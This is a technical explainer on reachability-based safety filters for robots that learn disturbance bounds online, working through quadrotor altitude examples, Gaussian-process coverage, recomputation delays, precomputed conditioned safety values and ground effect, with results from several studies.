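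Installing the result only requires replacing tables, but the vehicle may be outside the new safe set when the switch happens. A vehicle at 1.2 m and descending at 3 m/s is safe under a bound of 1.5 m/s², with 20 cm to spare. If the new bound is 3 m/s² everywhere, the vehicle's safety value becomes −0.3 m at the switch. The safe controller will take over and brake, but the guarantee covers only vehicles that start inside the new safe set.

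### The delay before a new safe set

The robot keeps moving while it relearns the bound and recomputes the safe set. When Fisac and colleagues relearned the bound in flight, the first update used 10 seconds of data and took about 2 seconds to compute. At 3 m/s, a quadrotor would cover 6 m in those 2 seconds, more than twice the height of the room. The new safe set comes too late for a descent that is already under way, so the vehicle needs other protection until then.

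Recomputation is also harder with more than two state variables. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites a computation for a four-variable system that took three days. Herbert and colleagues made recomputation feasible for a ten-variable quadrotor model by combining three techniques. They first split the model into three parts, one with four variables for each horizontal direction and one with two variables for the vertical. The split loses no accuracy because the three directions do not affect each other near hover. With 50 grid points per variable, it replaces a grid of about 10¹⁷ points with two grids of about six million points each and one of 2,500.

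They then used a *warm start*, beginning the computation with the old safety value instead of the present margin l(x), because the old value is usually closer to the answer. If the new disturbance bound is wider than the old one, the old value is too high, and further rounds lower it to the exact solution. If the new bound is narrower, the old value is too low and may not rise as it should. In an extreme case, a starting value of −1 at every state would never change, since no control could lead to a state with a better value. Earlier work had proved that a warm start gives either the exact value or a more cautious one, so any error is on the safe side.

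Their third technique was to run the computation on a coarse grid first and use the result as the starting value for the fine grid. On a 2015 laptop, an update after a change in the wind took these times:

| Method | One four-variable part (s) | All three parts (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Split model only | 5,752 | 11,288 |
| Split model and warm start | 659 | 1,327 |
| Split model, warm start and coarse grid first | 42 | 123 |

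In a full simulation, with the flight controller and the other tasks running on the same computer, the update took 207 seconds on average. Until the update finished, the quadrotor stayed within a smaller level set of its old safety value.

For the two-variable altitude model, the techniques reduced the average update from 2.60 to 0.13 seconds while the wind was constant. When Herbert and colleagues switched on the fan, the reduction was smaller, from 2.43 to 0.71 seconds, and it hardly shortened the wait for a new safe set, because collecting the data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the time. They suggested local updates next, which recompute the value only around the states where something has changed. Weekly and Bayen's solver for graphics processors has since removed much of the need for these speedups, but no solver can shorten the time the robot spends collecting samples.

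### Safety values computed in advance

A robot can skip the recomputation if it already has a safety value for every bound it might need. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) compute these values before deployment. They treat each quantity that might change, such as the disturbance bound, the control authority or the radius of an obstacle, as an additional state variable whose rate of change is zero. For the quadrotor, the state becomes (h, v, D), and the stopping-distance formula V = h − v²/(2(6 − D)) already gives the safety value as a function of D. If D rises from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s², the supervisor inserts the new number and, at 3 m/s, takes over at 1.0 m instead of 0.82 m.

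A grid quickly becomes too large as variables are added, so Borquez and colleagues use DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate the safety value. It draws random states, times and parameter values and penalises the network wherever its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality or the end condition. For a pursuit between two vehicles, with three state variables and one parameter, training took 75 minutes on one graphics card, hardly longer than without the parameter. Their largest example had nine state variables and three parameters.

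In the pursuit, an engine failure cut the fleeing vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 rad/s. A supervisor that looked up the value function for the reduced turning rate began evasive action at once, and the vehicle narrowly escaped. A supervisor that kept the original value function let the vehicle continue towards its goal for too long, and the two vehicles collided. The instant update did not restore the guarantee, because at the moment of the failure the vehicle was already in a state from which the pursuer could force a collision. It escaped only because the engine recovered in time.

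These were simulations, and Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the network's output. They list disturbance strength among the quantities the method can handle, but none of their experiments varied it.

### Disturbances that vary in space

Each member of such a family assumes one disturbance bound for the whole room and all future time. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) calls it naive for a supervisor to measure the disturbance at the vehicle's location and look up the safety value for that disturbance level.

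The room with the strong push near the floor shows how this fails. Descending at 3 m/s above half a metre, the quadrotor measures a push of 0.5 m/s², looks up the value for D = 0.5 and brakes at 0.82 m. It is still descending at 2.3 m/s when it reaches half a metre and meets the push of 3 m/s². The supervisor then looks up the value for D = 3, which is −0.42 m, and the quadrotor hits the floor at 1.6 m/s. Each look-up was instant and used the right bound for the quadrotor's position, but the quadrotor should have started braking at 1.05 m, before it had measured the stronger push below.

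Using the largest disturbance everywhere would prevent the crash but bring back the 1.5 m stopping height. Training a network for every possible pattern is impractical because a learned bound has a separate interval at each of thousands of grid points, and each interval would be a parameter.

Tonkens and colleagues reduce the pattern to a single number by describing it in time. A vehicle that moves through a disturbance that varies in space experiences one that varies in time. If the disturbance changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and the state moves by at most M units per second, the vehicle meets a change of at most L·M per second. They therefore train the safety value for a disturbance bound that grows steadily at some rate ṙ until it reaches a known maximum d_max. The vehicle must also have a fallback region, such as the open air above a city, in which it can stay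 safe even at the maximum. The time it has to get there is

t_return = (d_max − d_now)/ṙ.

A disturbance that starts at 0.5 m/s² and grows by 1 m/s² per second reaches its maximum of 3 m/s² in 2.5 seconds. The safety value then shows whether the vehicle can reach the fallback region within that time while the disturbance grows.

Always setting ṙ to its upper limit L·M would be safe as long as L, M and d_max are right. Tonkens and colleagues consider this too cautious and instead use the growth that the vehicle has recently measured, which weakens the protection. In the example room, the measured growth is zero everywhere above half a metre, so the bound never grows and the supervisor behaves like the naive one. A steep, smooth increase in the disturbance just below the vehicle would cause the same problem as a sudden jump, even though only the jump breaks the assumption of a limited rate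 of change.

They tested the method on a simulated drone that flew between buildings, with wind that grew exponentially towards the ground. The controller acted 40 times per second but received only four disturbance measurements per second. Each method flew 50 trajectories with ten goals each:

| Supervisor | Trajectories with a safety violation | Mean closest distance to a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Grid values for the measured disturbance | 96% | 1.09 |
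| Network values for the measured disturbance | 90% | 1.19 |
| Grid values for the maximum disturbance everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
| Grid values for a growing disturbance | 2% | 0.78 |
| Network values for a growing disturbance | 34% | 1.02 |

The growing bound was almost as safe as the worst-case bound and let the drone get much closer to its goals. However, the setting suits the method because the exponential wind's growth is already measurable high above the ground, which gives early warning. The difference between 2% and 34% comes largely from network errors, and many of the violations happened outside the windy areas.

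On Crazyflie drones flying among stacked boxes, the growing bound with a network kept the drone safe in all five trials, while under the naive supervisor it crashed in four of five. The drones were too sensitive for real gusts, so Tonkens and colleagues added artificial disturbances to the measured state. The trials therefore test how the supervisor responds to a changing disturbance on real hardware, but not whether it can measure real wind.

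### A conditioned safety value on a full-scale car

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, used a precomputed family of safety values on a full-scale electric car. Their network takes as input the eight variables of the car's state, the track boundaries over the next 254 m, the friction between tyres and road, and a scale for the disturbance. The car's centre of gravity must stay between the boundaries. At each step, the supervisor compares 129 candidate commands and applies the one closest to the driver's that keeps the safety value high enough.

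In simulations on 11 circuits that the network had not seen in training, a deliberately poor controller left the track in every trial without the supervisor, and in none with the supervisor and the right friction value. The average speed was 13.07 m/s, compared with 13.16 m/s for networks trained on each circuit separately, so using one network for many tracks reduced speed by only about 0.7%.

A wrong friction value was much more harmful. Errors of up to about 0.10 caused no violations, but at a true friction of 0.92, a value 0.20 too high led to violations in 43% of trials, and one 0.20 too low in 40%. Assuming too little grip is dangerous because it gives the supervisor a model that wrongly predicts how the real car will respond to its corrections. Overestimating a disturbance bound, by contrast, restricts the robot but keeps the guarantee, because the wider bound still contains the real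 disturbance. Sahin and colleagues also tried taking the lowest safety value over a band of 10% on either side of the assumed friction, which is closer to using a disturbance bound. With the band centred on the true value, there were no violations and the average speed on the unseen circuits fell to 12.66 m/s.

For the hardware test, a professional driver tried to force the car out of its lane on a closed, dry course. The supervisor changed the driver's commands 84% of the time and kept the car in its lane in every session, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s and accelerations close to 1 g. It also kept the car in its lane with assumed friction values from 0.80 to 1.00, when the surface's identified value was 0.92. In simulation, the first failures had occurred at assumed values of 0.72 and 1.12, which Sahin and colleagues did not try on the car.

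This is strong evidence that a car can use a precomputed safety value in real time near the limit of its tyres. It covers only the last part of the learning loop, because the engineers supplied the friction value and the disturbance scale instead of having the car estimate them from residuals. The network also treats both as constant over its 12-second horizon. A wet patch around the next bend would therefore pose the same problem as the strong push near the quadrotor's floor, because the car could measure the lower friction only after reaching the patch.

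## Which states the bound must be right about

A learned bound has an interval for every grid point, and some of those intervals will miss the real disturbance. On a grid of 2,500 points, 125 of the 95% intervals are expected to miss. The usual safety proof allows no misses, because it assumes that the bound is right throughout the constraint set. Fisac and colleagues proved that safety only requires the bound to be right along a single level set.

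### One correct level set

The proof starts from a property of the safety value that the ordinary switching rule does not use. Once V has stopped changing with the time horizon, every state in the safe set has some control that keeps V from falling, whatever disturbance within the bound occurs. If even the best control let V fall at some state, the next round of the computation would lower the value there, so the computation would not have finished. The safe controller can therefore hold V above any nonnegative level, such as 0.5 m, so every level set at or above zero encloses an invariant set.

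Such a set stays invariant if the real disturbance is within the bound along the set's edge, even if it exceeds the bound in places inside. A wrong bound in the interior can make V fall when it should not, but the state can leave the set only through the edge, where the safe controller works as computed.

If the real disturbance is within the bound at every state on the level set V = α, the safe controller keeps V at or above α forever from any state where V is at least α. A vehicle with a safety value of 0.8 m therefore needs the bound to hold on one level set between 0 and 0.8 m. Under the safe controller, its safety value may fall to that level but not below it.

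In the room where the air pushes down at 3 m/s² in the lowest half metre and at 0.5 m/s² above it, a bound of ±1.5 m/s² everywhere is wrong only in the lowest half metre. The zero level set passes through that layer, but the level set at 0.5 stays at or above half a metre, so the bound is right all along it. A quadrotor descending at 3 m/s meets the level set at 0.5 at a height of 1.5 m. If the safe controller takes over there, the vehicle stops at 0.68 m.

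The ordinary rule switches to the safe controller only when V reaches zero, at 1.0 m, and the vehicle hits the floor at 0.7 m/s. A correct level set helps only if the safe controller takes over before the state has passed it. Fisac and colleagues point out that their result does not show which level set to rely on, or whether a correct one exists.

### The level sets of the altitude example

For the quadrotor in the 2.8 m room, each level set is a closed curve in the plane of speed and altitude. With D = 1.5 m/s², the level set at α has two curved stretches:

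descending at speed v: h = α + v²/9

climbing at speed w: h = 2.8 − α − w²/16.6.

The second formula relies on gravity to slow the vehicle. With zero thrust and the worst upward disturbance, a climbing vehicle slows at 9.8 − 1.5 = 8.3 m/s².

Two straight segments, at heights α and 2.8 − α, close the curve. On the lower one the vehicle climbs away from the floor, and on the upper one it descends away from the ceiling. V rises on both segments whatever the disturbance, so a wrong bound there is harmless. The bound has to be right on the two parabolas, where the vehicle is mostly descending or climbing fast.

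At α = 0, the descents on the curve reach 5.0 m/s just below the ceiling, and the climbs reach 6.8 m/s just above the floor. A competent controller has little reason to fly at these speeds. One that never exceeds 1 m/s can reach the parabolas only in the lowest 11 cm and the highest 6 cm of the room. As the learner gets better at smooth flight, it collects even less data at the edge of the safe set.

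The inner level sets are easier to measure. The one at α = 1.2 spans heights from 1.2 to 1.6 m, descents up to 1.9 m/s and climbs up to 2.6 m/s, and a few minutes of ordinary flight might cover much of it. A supervisor that relies on this level set, though, has to keep the vehicle in a band 40 cm high. The outer level sets leave the learner more room to practise, but it has the least data for them.

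### Wrong bounds that do no harm

A vehicle can stay safe even if every level set of V includes states where the disturbance bound is wrong. Suppose an air vent creates a downward push of 3 m/s² between 1.2 and 1.6 m, while the push elsewhere is 0.5 m/s² and the bound is still ±1.5 m/s². Every level set passes through this jet, where the bound is wrong. If the vehicle enters the jet at the edge of the safe set, descending at 3.8 m/s under full thrust, V falls to −0.13 m by the time it leaves. The vehicle would then hit the floor under the worst disturbance within the bound. But the push below the jet is only 0.5 m/s², so the vehicle brakes at 5.5 m/s² and stops 11 cm above the floor.

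The direction of the error also matters, since an upward push beyond the bound only helps a descending vehicle stop. Fisac and colleagues account for this with an inequality. If the bound is right at a state with probability q, the safe controller keeps V from falling there with probability at least q. The probability is usually higher because many disturbances outside the bound are favourable.

A trajectory reaches only part of the curve. A vehicle descending at 3 m/s meets the edge at 1.0 m and can then only follow the lowest metre of the parabola down. Errors in the bound for faster descents, or for climbs near the ceiling, do not affect this manoeuvre.

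*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the bound was wrong at one grid point, yet the computed safe set contained no unsafe state. The system had two state variables and one control. The simulation used 100 noise-free measurements and an ellipse of possible velocities for every state and control. In the least cautious setting, the ellipses extended 4.26 standard deviations from the mean, but the real dynamics at that grid point lay 4.41 standard deviations away.

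### Pointwise and joint coverage

The 95% that Fisac and colleagues used is *pointwise coverage*, the probability that the interval at one given state contains the disturbance there. The level-set condition needs *joint coverage*, the probability that the intervals are right at all states of the level set at once. Joint coverage can be much lower. If the edge consisted of n patches with independent errors, the probabilities would be:

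| Number of patches n | All intervals right | No error in the harmful direction | Standard deviations needed for 95% joint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 2.80 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 3.08 |

The second column is 0.95ⁿ. The third is 0.975ⁿ, because half of the misses are in the harmless direction.

Errors at nearby states are correlated because the disturbance changes gradually. If the interval at one state is right, the interval 5 cm away is probably right too, and with perfect correlation the joint coverage would be 0.95 for any n. For intervals centred on the mean, no pattern of correlation can push the joint coverage below the second column, by an inequality of Šidák discussed in *Confidence Regions for Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions*. Ellipses like those of Oh and colleagues need the more general Gaussian correlation inequality,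 which Royen proved in 2014. *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality* (Latała and Matlak, 2015) presents the proof. If only errors in the harmful direction count, the third column is a lower limit on the joint coverage when the correlations are positive, as they usually are between neighbouring states.

The number of patches depends on the length scales. Suppose that the vehicle has never flown near the edge, that the length scales are 0.5 m in altitude and 1 m/s in speed, and that the 95% interval at the edge is ±1.5 m/s². Measured in length scales, the two parabolas of the level set at zero are about 17 long in total. Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of times a Gaussian process crosses a given level, predicts

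exp(−z²/2)/π

exits from the interval per length scale, or 0.047 for z = 1.96. One length scale of unvisited edge therefore carries about as much risk as one independent patch. The bound is right along both parabolas with a probability of about 0.4, and free of harmful errors with a probability of a little over 0.6. For a single descent at 3 m/s, which tests at most four length scales, the second figure is about 0.9.

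So 95% intervals do not give a 95% guarantee, although a crash in any one descent is much less likely than the joint coverage suggests. Correlation also means that where the bound is wrong, it tends to be wrong over a long stretch, and the loss of safety value V grows with the length of that stretch. A downward push that exceeds the bound by 1.5 m/s² reduces V by 2 cm if it lasts for 5 cm of descent, and by 17 cm if it lasts for half a metre.

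Wider intervals can restore the joint coverage while making the bound only moderately more conservative. For the unvisited edge above, 95% joint coverage requires about 3.1 standard deviations instead of 1.96, which widens the bound from ±1.5 to ±2.4 m/s². The height needed at 3 m/s rises from 1.0 to 1.24 m, and the share of the room in which the learner may descend at that speed falls from 64% to 56%. The change is moderate because Gaussian tails fall off so quickly that even many more patches require only slightly wider intervals.

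### Global confidence

Fisac and colleagues turn the level-set condition into a switching rule. They define the *global confidence* γ(x) as the probability, given all measurements so far, that at least one level set between zero and the present safety value is correct:

γ(x) = P( for some α between 0 and V(x), d(y) is within the bound at every state y with V(y) = α ).

The learner may act while V(x) is positive and γ(x) is above a threshold γ₀ chosen by the designer. Otherwise the safe controller takes over. If γ(x) equals γ₀ when the safe controller takes over, and it keeps control from then on, the vehicle remains safe forever with probability at least γ₀. The actual probability may be higher, since a vehicle can stay safe even without a correct level set.

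The supervisor can therefore intervene well inside the safe set. As the vehicle approaches the edge, fewer level sets remain between its value of V and zero, so γ falls unless new measurements raise it. When the safe controller has full control, the vehicle usually moves to higher values of V, where more level sets are available, and the learner may regain control.

The threshold γ₀ has to be chosen to match the confidence level of the intervals. In the example with an unvisited edge, γ is only about 0.4 just inside the edge, so combining 95% pointwise intervals with γ₀ = 0.9 would keep the learner out of that region from the start. At V = 1.2 m, the nearest level set is only about five length scales long, and the intervals are correct along it with a probability of roughly 0.7 even without data.

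A computer cannot check the infinitely many states on a level set, so Fisac and colleagues replaced them with sample points. The disturbance changes at a limited rate, so a dense enough sample represents the whole curve. With S level sets and I points on each, γ becomes the probability of an event involving S × I jointly Gaussian variables. They used a numerical integration method that Alan Genz published in 1992 and reported that such methods were efficient only up to about 25 dimensions, which allows, for example, five level sets with five points each. Five points on a curve 17 length scales long leave gaps of more than three length scales, in which the disturbance can leave the bound and return undetected. If errors were independent, the bound would be right at all five points with probability 0.77, but it is right along the whole curve with a probability of only about 0.4.

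Their remedy is to compute a lower bound on γ by treating each level set separately:

γ(x) ≥ the largest value, over all α between 0 and V(x), of P( the bound is right on the whole level set at α ).

Each level set can then have its own 25 points. In the altitude example, the points are about 0.7 length scales apart, which is close enough for a fair estimate. The lower bound leaves out the chance that one level set is right when another is wrong. If two level sets were each right with probability 0.4, independently, γ would be 0.64, but the lower bound would still be 0.4. The gap between γ and the lower bound is smaller for neighbouring level sets, which tend to be right or wrong together.

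A finite sample still misses errors between its points, so the computed "lower bound" can exceed the real γ. The problem grows quickly with the number of state variables. In a system with four, the edge of the safe set is a three-dimensional surface, and 25 points amount to about three in each direction. Fisac and colleagues also found the calculation too slow for many on-board computers. In their flights they used a faster check, the local confidence, which concerns only the vehicle's present state.

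### Beyond 25 dimensions

Later methods have removed the limit of 25, which may have come from the software rather than the mathematics. Fisac and colleagues ran their controllers in MATLAB, whose standard routine for these probabilities rejects more than 25 dimensions. A 2013 reply on the MATLAB user forum, under the question *How can I us the mvncdf function for more than 25 dimensions?*, calls this a forced limit that users can edit out at their own risk. Cao and Katzfuss (2023), in *Linear-Cost Vecchia Approximation of Multivariate Normal Probabilities*, note that a standard R package for Genz's method accepts up to 1,000.

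Cao and Katzfuss go further by letting each variable depend directly on only a few dozen of its neighbours, since distant points add little once the nearby ones are known. Computing time then grows in proportion to the number of points instead of its cube. In one test that closely matches the level-set problem, they computed the probability that a Gaussian process stays between −1 and 1 at every point of a square grid, for 900 and for 6,400 points. In the tests with 900 points, their method was about as accurate as the best existing one and took 90% less time.

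Simulation avoids the integral. A computer draws many complete disturbance functions from the Gaussian process, checks each one against the bound at all points, and calculates the share that pass. With 1,000 functions, the estimated probability has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, however many points there are. Statisticians use this approach to map regions where, for example, pollution exceeds a legal limit. Zhang, Abdulah and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Precision GPU Acceleration for Confidence Regions of Spatial Excursion Sets*, warn that high confidence at each location does not guarantee high confidence in the region as a whole, as the table above also shows. Their simulations on graphics processors produced regions whose joint coverage was close to the intended 90%.

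Oh and colleagues applied simulation to reachability. They drew 1,000 functions at 15,129 combinations of state and control and recorded each function's largest error in standard deviations from the mean. The 901st smallest of these errors, 4.73, is the width that gives 90% joint coverage. A pointwise 90% ellipse for their two-component velocity would need only 2.15. Even with the larger width, the computed safe set contained 74.6% of the states in the real one. A formula they derived to also cover the states between the grid points gave a width of 6.45 and reduced the share to 63.0%.

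Their condition is stricter than Fisac and colleagues' because it requires the ellipses to be right at every state and control, rather than along one level set. The same simulation could estimate the global confidence directly. For each sampled function, the computer would find the lowest level set on which the bound is right, and γ(x) would be the share of functions for which this level is at most V(x). Since γ depends on the state only through V(x), the supervisor would need only a short table of γ against V, updated as measurements arrive. For the altitude model, with 2,500 grid points and 1,000 functions, this takes on the order of ten billion arithmetic operations, or about a second on an ordinary laptop.

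A four-variable grid with six million points is still too large for exact simulation, because the table of correlations between its points would have 36 trillion entries. However, the points carry much less independent information than six million unrelated values would. In a second experiment by Oh and colleagues, with smooth kernels, fewer than 200 independent random numbers reproduced the variation at 10,000 points almost exactly.

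All these methods compute joint coverage assuming that the Gaussian process describes the real disturbance. Oh and colleagues confirmed their 90% figure by checking the width against 10,000 new functions in each of 100 repetitions, and on average 90.0% stayed within it. The new functions came from the same Gaussian process as the width, so the test confirms the calculation but does not show whether a real disturbance would behave like those functions.

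## What the learned bound says where no data exist

At the edge of the safe set, a Gaussian process gives an interval that depends almost entirely on the assumptions built into the process, because a competent controller seldom flies there and so collects few measurements there. The interval depends largely on the measurements only near the samples.

### The return to the prior

As the state x moves away from the data, its kernel values with the measured states shrink towards zero, and the distribution of the disturbance returns to what it was before the first measurement. Statisticians call this original distribution the *prior*. It has mean zero and standard deviation σ_f, so the 95% interval far from all samples is

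[ −1.96 σ_f, 1.96 σ_f ].

The squared exponential kernel makes the return quick. At a distance r from a single noise-free sample, the half-width of the interval is

1.96 σ_f √( 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²) ),

where ℓ is the length scale. Half a length scale from the sample, the interval already has 47% of its full width. At one length scale it has 80%, and at two it has 99%.

So in an unvisited state, the bound is based on the assumptions that the designer's model is right on average and that its errors have a typical size of σ_f. Fisac and colleagues make the first assumption beforehand by setting the mean to zero, while they fit σ_f only to residuals from visited states. Near an unvisited floor, the bound's width therefore reflects how large the disturbance has been elsewhere. The bound is too narrow if the air near the floor is rougher than the air higher up and too wide if it is calmer, but the robot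 would have recorded the same residuals in either case.

### Two signal scales in the same room

Suppose the quadrotor has flown only in the upper part of the room and its lowest measurement, at 1.0 m, showed zero disturbance. To keep the arithmetic short, we let the kernel depend only on altitude, with a length scale of 0.5 m, and ignore measurement noise. Below 1.0 m we use only the lowest sample, and above 1.0 m we treat the disturbance as known to be zero.

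The signal scale could have very different values. A designer who has seen the vehicle struggle in front of an air vent might set it to 3.5 m/s². A fit to calm flight might return 0.3 m/s². The two settings agree perfectly at 1.0 m and then separate:

| Altitude (m) | Distance below the data (m) | Half-width, signal scale 3.5 (m/s²) | Half-width, signal scale 0.3 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.28 |
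| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 0.58 |

With the larger scale, the half-width reaches the control authority of 6 m/s² at an altitude of about 0.40 m. Below that, the worst disturbance pulls down harder than full thrust pushes up. Under that disturbance, a vehicle that hovers at 0.35 m, or sinks into the layer at any speed, accelerates towards the floor whatever the controller does. Only a vehicle that is already climbing can get out, and from the floor it would need an upward speed of about 0.65 m/s. The computation therefore treats 0.40 m as the floor for every hovering or descending vehicle, even though there is no object at that height and the real air may be still.

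The safety value V drops abruptly at this boundary, unlike at a real floor. A vehicle that can just stop at 0.40 m keeps 0.40 m of real clearance, so V is 0.40 m. A vehicle descending slightly faster enters the layer, where the worst-case disturbance in the game pushes it through the floor, so V is negative. For descending vehicles, the level sets of V between 0 and 0.40 m therefore all lie on the same curve. A designer who relies on V shrinking gradually as danger approaches would get no warning here.

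The bound also weakens the guaranteed braking above the layer. Between 1.0 and 0.40 m, full thrust against the worst disturbance can stop a descent no faster than 1.7 m/s. A vehicle descending at 3 m/s has to start braking at 1.5 m, compared with 0.75 m if the disturbance were known to be zero all the way down.

With the smaller scale, the half-width never exceeds 0.6 m/s² and the safe set extends to the real floor. The vehicle can descend at 3 m/s until it reaches a height of 0.81 m, so at that speed the learner can use 71% of the height of a 2.8 m room, compared with 46% under the larger scale.

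Which setting is better depends on the unmeasured air near the floor. If the lowest half metre is as calm as the rest of the room, the larger scale rules out 40 cm of usable space, including the 0.1 m height at which Fisac and colleagues commanded their quadrotor to hover. If the air there pushes the vehicle down at 3 m/s², as in the earlier example, a vehicle using the smaller scale starts to brake at 0.81 m and hits the floor at 1.5 m/s. With the larger scale, it stops at 0.75 m, above the disturbed air.

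More samples from the upper part of the room change this only a little. A second reading of zero at 1.5 m lowers the apparent floor from 0.40 to about 0.35 m. The length scale has a larger effect. If the disturbance at altitude varies so slowly that the fit returns 2 m instead of 0.5 m, the half-width at the floor falls from 6.8 to 3.2 m/s² even with the larger signal scale, and the obstacle disappears. In that case, the robot has only extrapolated its measurements further down, without learning anything new about the floor.

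Speed can create the same kind of obstacle if the kernel includes it. Suppose the speed length scale is 1 m/s, the signal scale is 3.5 m/s², and the vehicle has never descended faster than 1 m/s. The half-width then passes 6 m/s² at a descent speed of about 2.2 m/s. Under this bound, the vehicle has no guaranteed way to slow down from a faster descent, so the computation rules out those speeds at every altitude, even in parts of the room where the vehicle has hovered for hours.

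### Fitting the signal scale to visited states

After a calm flight, the smaller signal scale has a clearly higher likelihood than the larger one. The residuals can support the smaller scale at 1.0 m and above, where the vehicle has flown, but they cannot show that it applies at 0.1 m. The kernel extends it to the floor because it uses a single signal scale for the whole room. Statisticians call such a kernel *stationary* because the covariance between two states depends only on the distance between them, not on where they are.

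Even if it did, a short flight would give a poor estimate of it. The part of the room between 1.0 and 2.8 m is only 3.6 length scales high, so thousands of readings there may constrain the signal scale about as well as four independent ones. Four independent readings with a typical size of 0.3 m/s² give a 95% confidence range of 0.18 to 0.86 m/s² for the real scale.

The learned bound does not account for this range. If the real scale is 0.86 m/s² and the fit returned 0.3, a nominal 95% interval contains the disturbance at a distant state only about half the time. If the real scale near the floor is 3.5 m/s², it does so 13% of the time. The probability that the intervals contain the disturbance at every state along a level set is lower still.

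A single surprising sample can change the fit greatly. Adding a fifth independent reading of −3 m/s² to the four above raises the typical size of the readings from 0.3 to 1.4 m/s², and the half-width grows from 0.6 to 2.7 m/s² everywhere in the room that is far from data. The first visit to a disturbed region can therefore shrink the safe set in unrelated places, though only at the next fit.

### Flights with a relearned bound

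Fisac and colleagues found that a learned bound was too narrow on a real quadrotor. The vehicle followed the same reference and started with the same constant bound as in the free-fall experiment, but with hand-tuned weights. At about 12 seconds, the system installed a second, larger safe set based on the first 10 seconds of data.

The second set was too permissive. Shortly after the switch, the vehicle measured disturbances that repeatedly came close to the new bound. An online check of the bound then handed control to the safe controller several times, which kept the vehicle away from the ground. A few seconds later, the system computed a third safe set from the first 20 seconds of data. This set fell between the first two, and under it the vehicle resumed its descents and the check did not intervene again.

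The third safe set was smaller than the second, although it used twice as much data. With fixed settings, more samples can only reduce the standard deviation at each state, so the set must have shrunk because the mean shifted, the settings were refitted, or both. Fisac and colleagues attribute the poor second bound to the small number of data points behind it. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since a fit to a few similar readings can easily return too small a signal scale.

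This flight shows that a bound with a nominal 95% level at every state can be visibly wrong within seconds of being installed. It does not show that the second safe set would have caused a crash, because it was a single flight and the check intervened. The vehicle stayed inside the fourth and final safe set for the whole flight, including the time before the system had computed that set.

Akametalu describes flights from the 2014 work in which a bound that was too narrow led to crashes. The initial bound was a tenth of the one in the preceding experiment. The quadrotor flew for 60 seconds with the ordinary switching rule and for 60 seconds with an early version of the online check, starting with the same safe set both times. The reference path stayed inside the constraint set. With the ordinary rule, the quadrotor left the computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice in succession.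 With the check, it retreated to the part of the room with the highest safety value and did not crash.

The researchers deliberately made the bound too narrow here, so the runs test the consequences of such a bound and not how often learning produces one. The bound was also wrong everywhere, which made the error easy to notice from the first seconds. An error confined to the lowest half metre would not be noticeable during a flight at 1.5 m.

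### Ground effect

The disturbance near a floor should differ from that higher up, because the air that rotors push downwards cannot flow away freely close to a surface. Pressure builds up under the vehicle and gives it extra lift, which engineers call *ground effect*.

Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, compare their measurements with a standard formula for this lift. For a single rotor of radius R at height z, it multiplies the thrust by

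1 / ( 1 − (R/4z)² ).

For a rotor radius of 12 cm, the formula gives these values, where the third column applies to a vehicle at hover thrust:

| Height of the rotor (m) | Extra thrust | Extra upward acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.09% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| 0.24 | 1.6% | 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.06 | 33% | 3.3 |

At 1.0 m, ground effect is far smaller than the noise in a typical residual, which was 0.14 m/s² in the earlier example with readings 0.1 s apart. A quadrotor that has never flown lower therefore has practically no evidence of it. Most of the change happens within the last 20 cm above the floor, a much shorter distance than a length scale of 0.5 m implies. Both the size of the disturbance and the distance over which it changes are different near the floor, which violates the assumption of a stationary kernel.

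The formula is only a rough guide for a quadrotor. *Hoverflie* (2026) reports test-bench results in which the extra thrust of multirotors persisted up to five rotor radii above the ground, well beyond the single-rotor prediction. Published peak values also vary widely, so a designer who knows that ground effect exists still does not know how strong it will be for a particular vehicle. *Empirical Study of Ground Proximity Effects for Small-scale Electroaerodynamic Thrusters* (2023) cites gains of around 15% for a single nine-inch rotor and 20% for a quadrotor arrangement, but about 75% for another single rotor. In *Ground-Effect-Aware Modeling and Control for Multicopters*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) mounted a whole quadrotor on a force sensor above an adjustable board and measured a change of around 30%.

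When Shi and colleagues ordered a drone to land with a controller that left out ground effect, the extra lift kept it from reaching the ground, and its final height was off by 13 cm. A neural network trained on the measured disturbance removed this error. An expert pilot collected the training data by flying the drone by hand at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 m, so that there would be data from near the ground before the learned controller flew there.

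Even these data, which covered vertical speeds of up to 1 m/s, included no descents between 1 and 2 m/s. Shi and colleagues trained one network with a limit on how steeply its output could change, and another without. For those descents, the first network gave much smoother predictions, which they describe as generalising to new inputs. However, they compared the two networks' predictions there only with each other, not with measured forces. A smooth prediction is plausible for air drag, but it is weak evidence about the edge of the safe set, where fast descent and low altitude occur together.

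Yang and colleagues came closer to testing extrapolation. A standard model that works well at 2 m makes the sideways drag on the rotors proportional to the square root of the thrust. A quadrotor needs less thrust near the ground, so the model predicted that drag would be about 5% lower at 0.1 m than at 2.0 m. The measured drop was about 40%, and the researchers could not explain the difference theoretically.

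They also found a torque that tends to level a tilted vehicle near the ground, because the lower rotors gain more lift than the higher ones. The torque grew as the vehicle descended, peaked at a height of about 0.18 m, and then weakened. A robot that had measured it only down to 0.2 m would have recorded a steady increase and no sign of the reversal.

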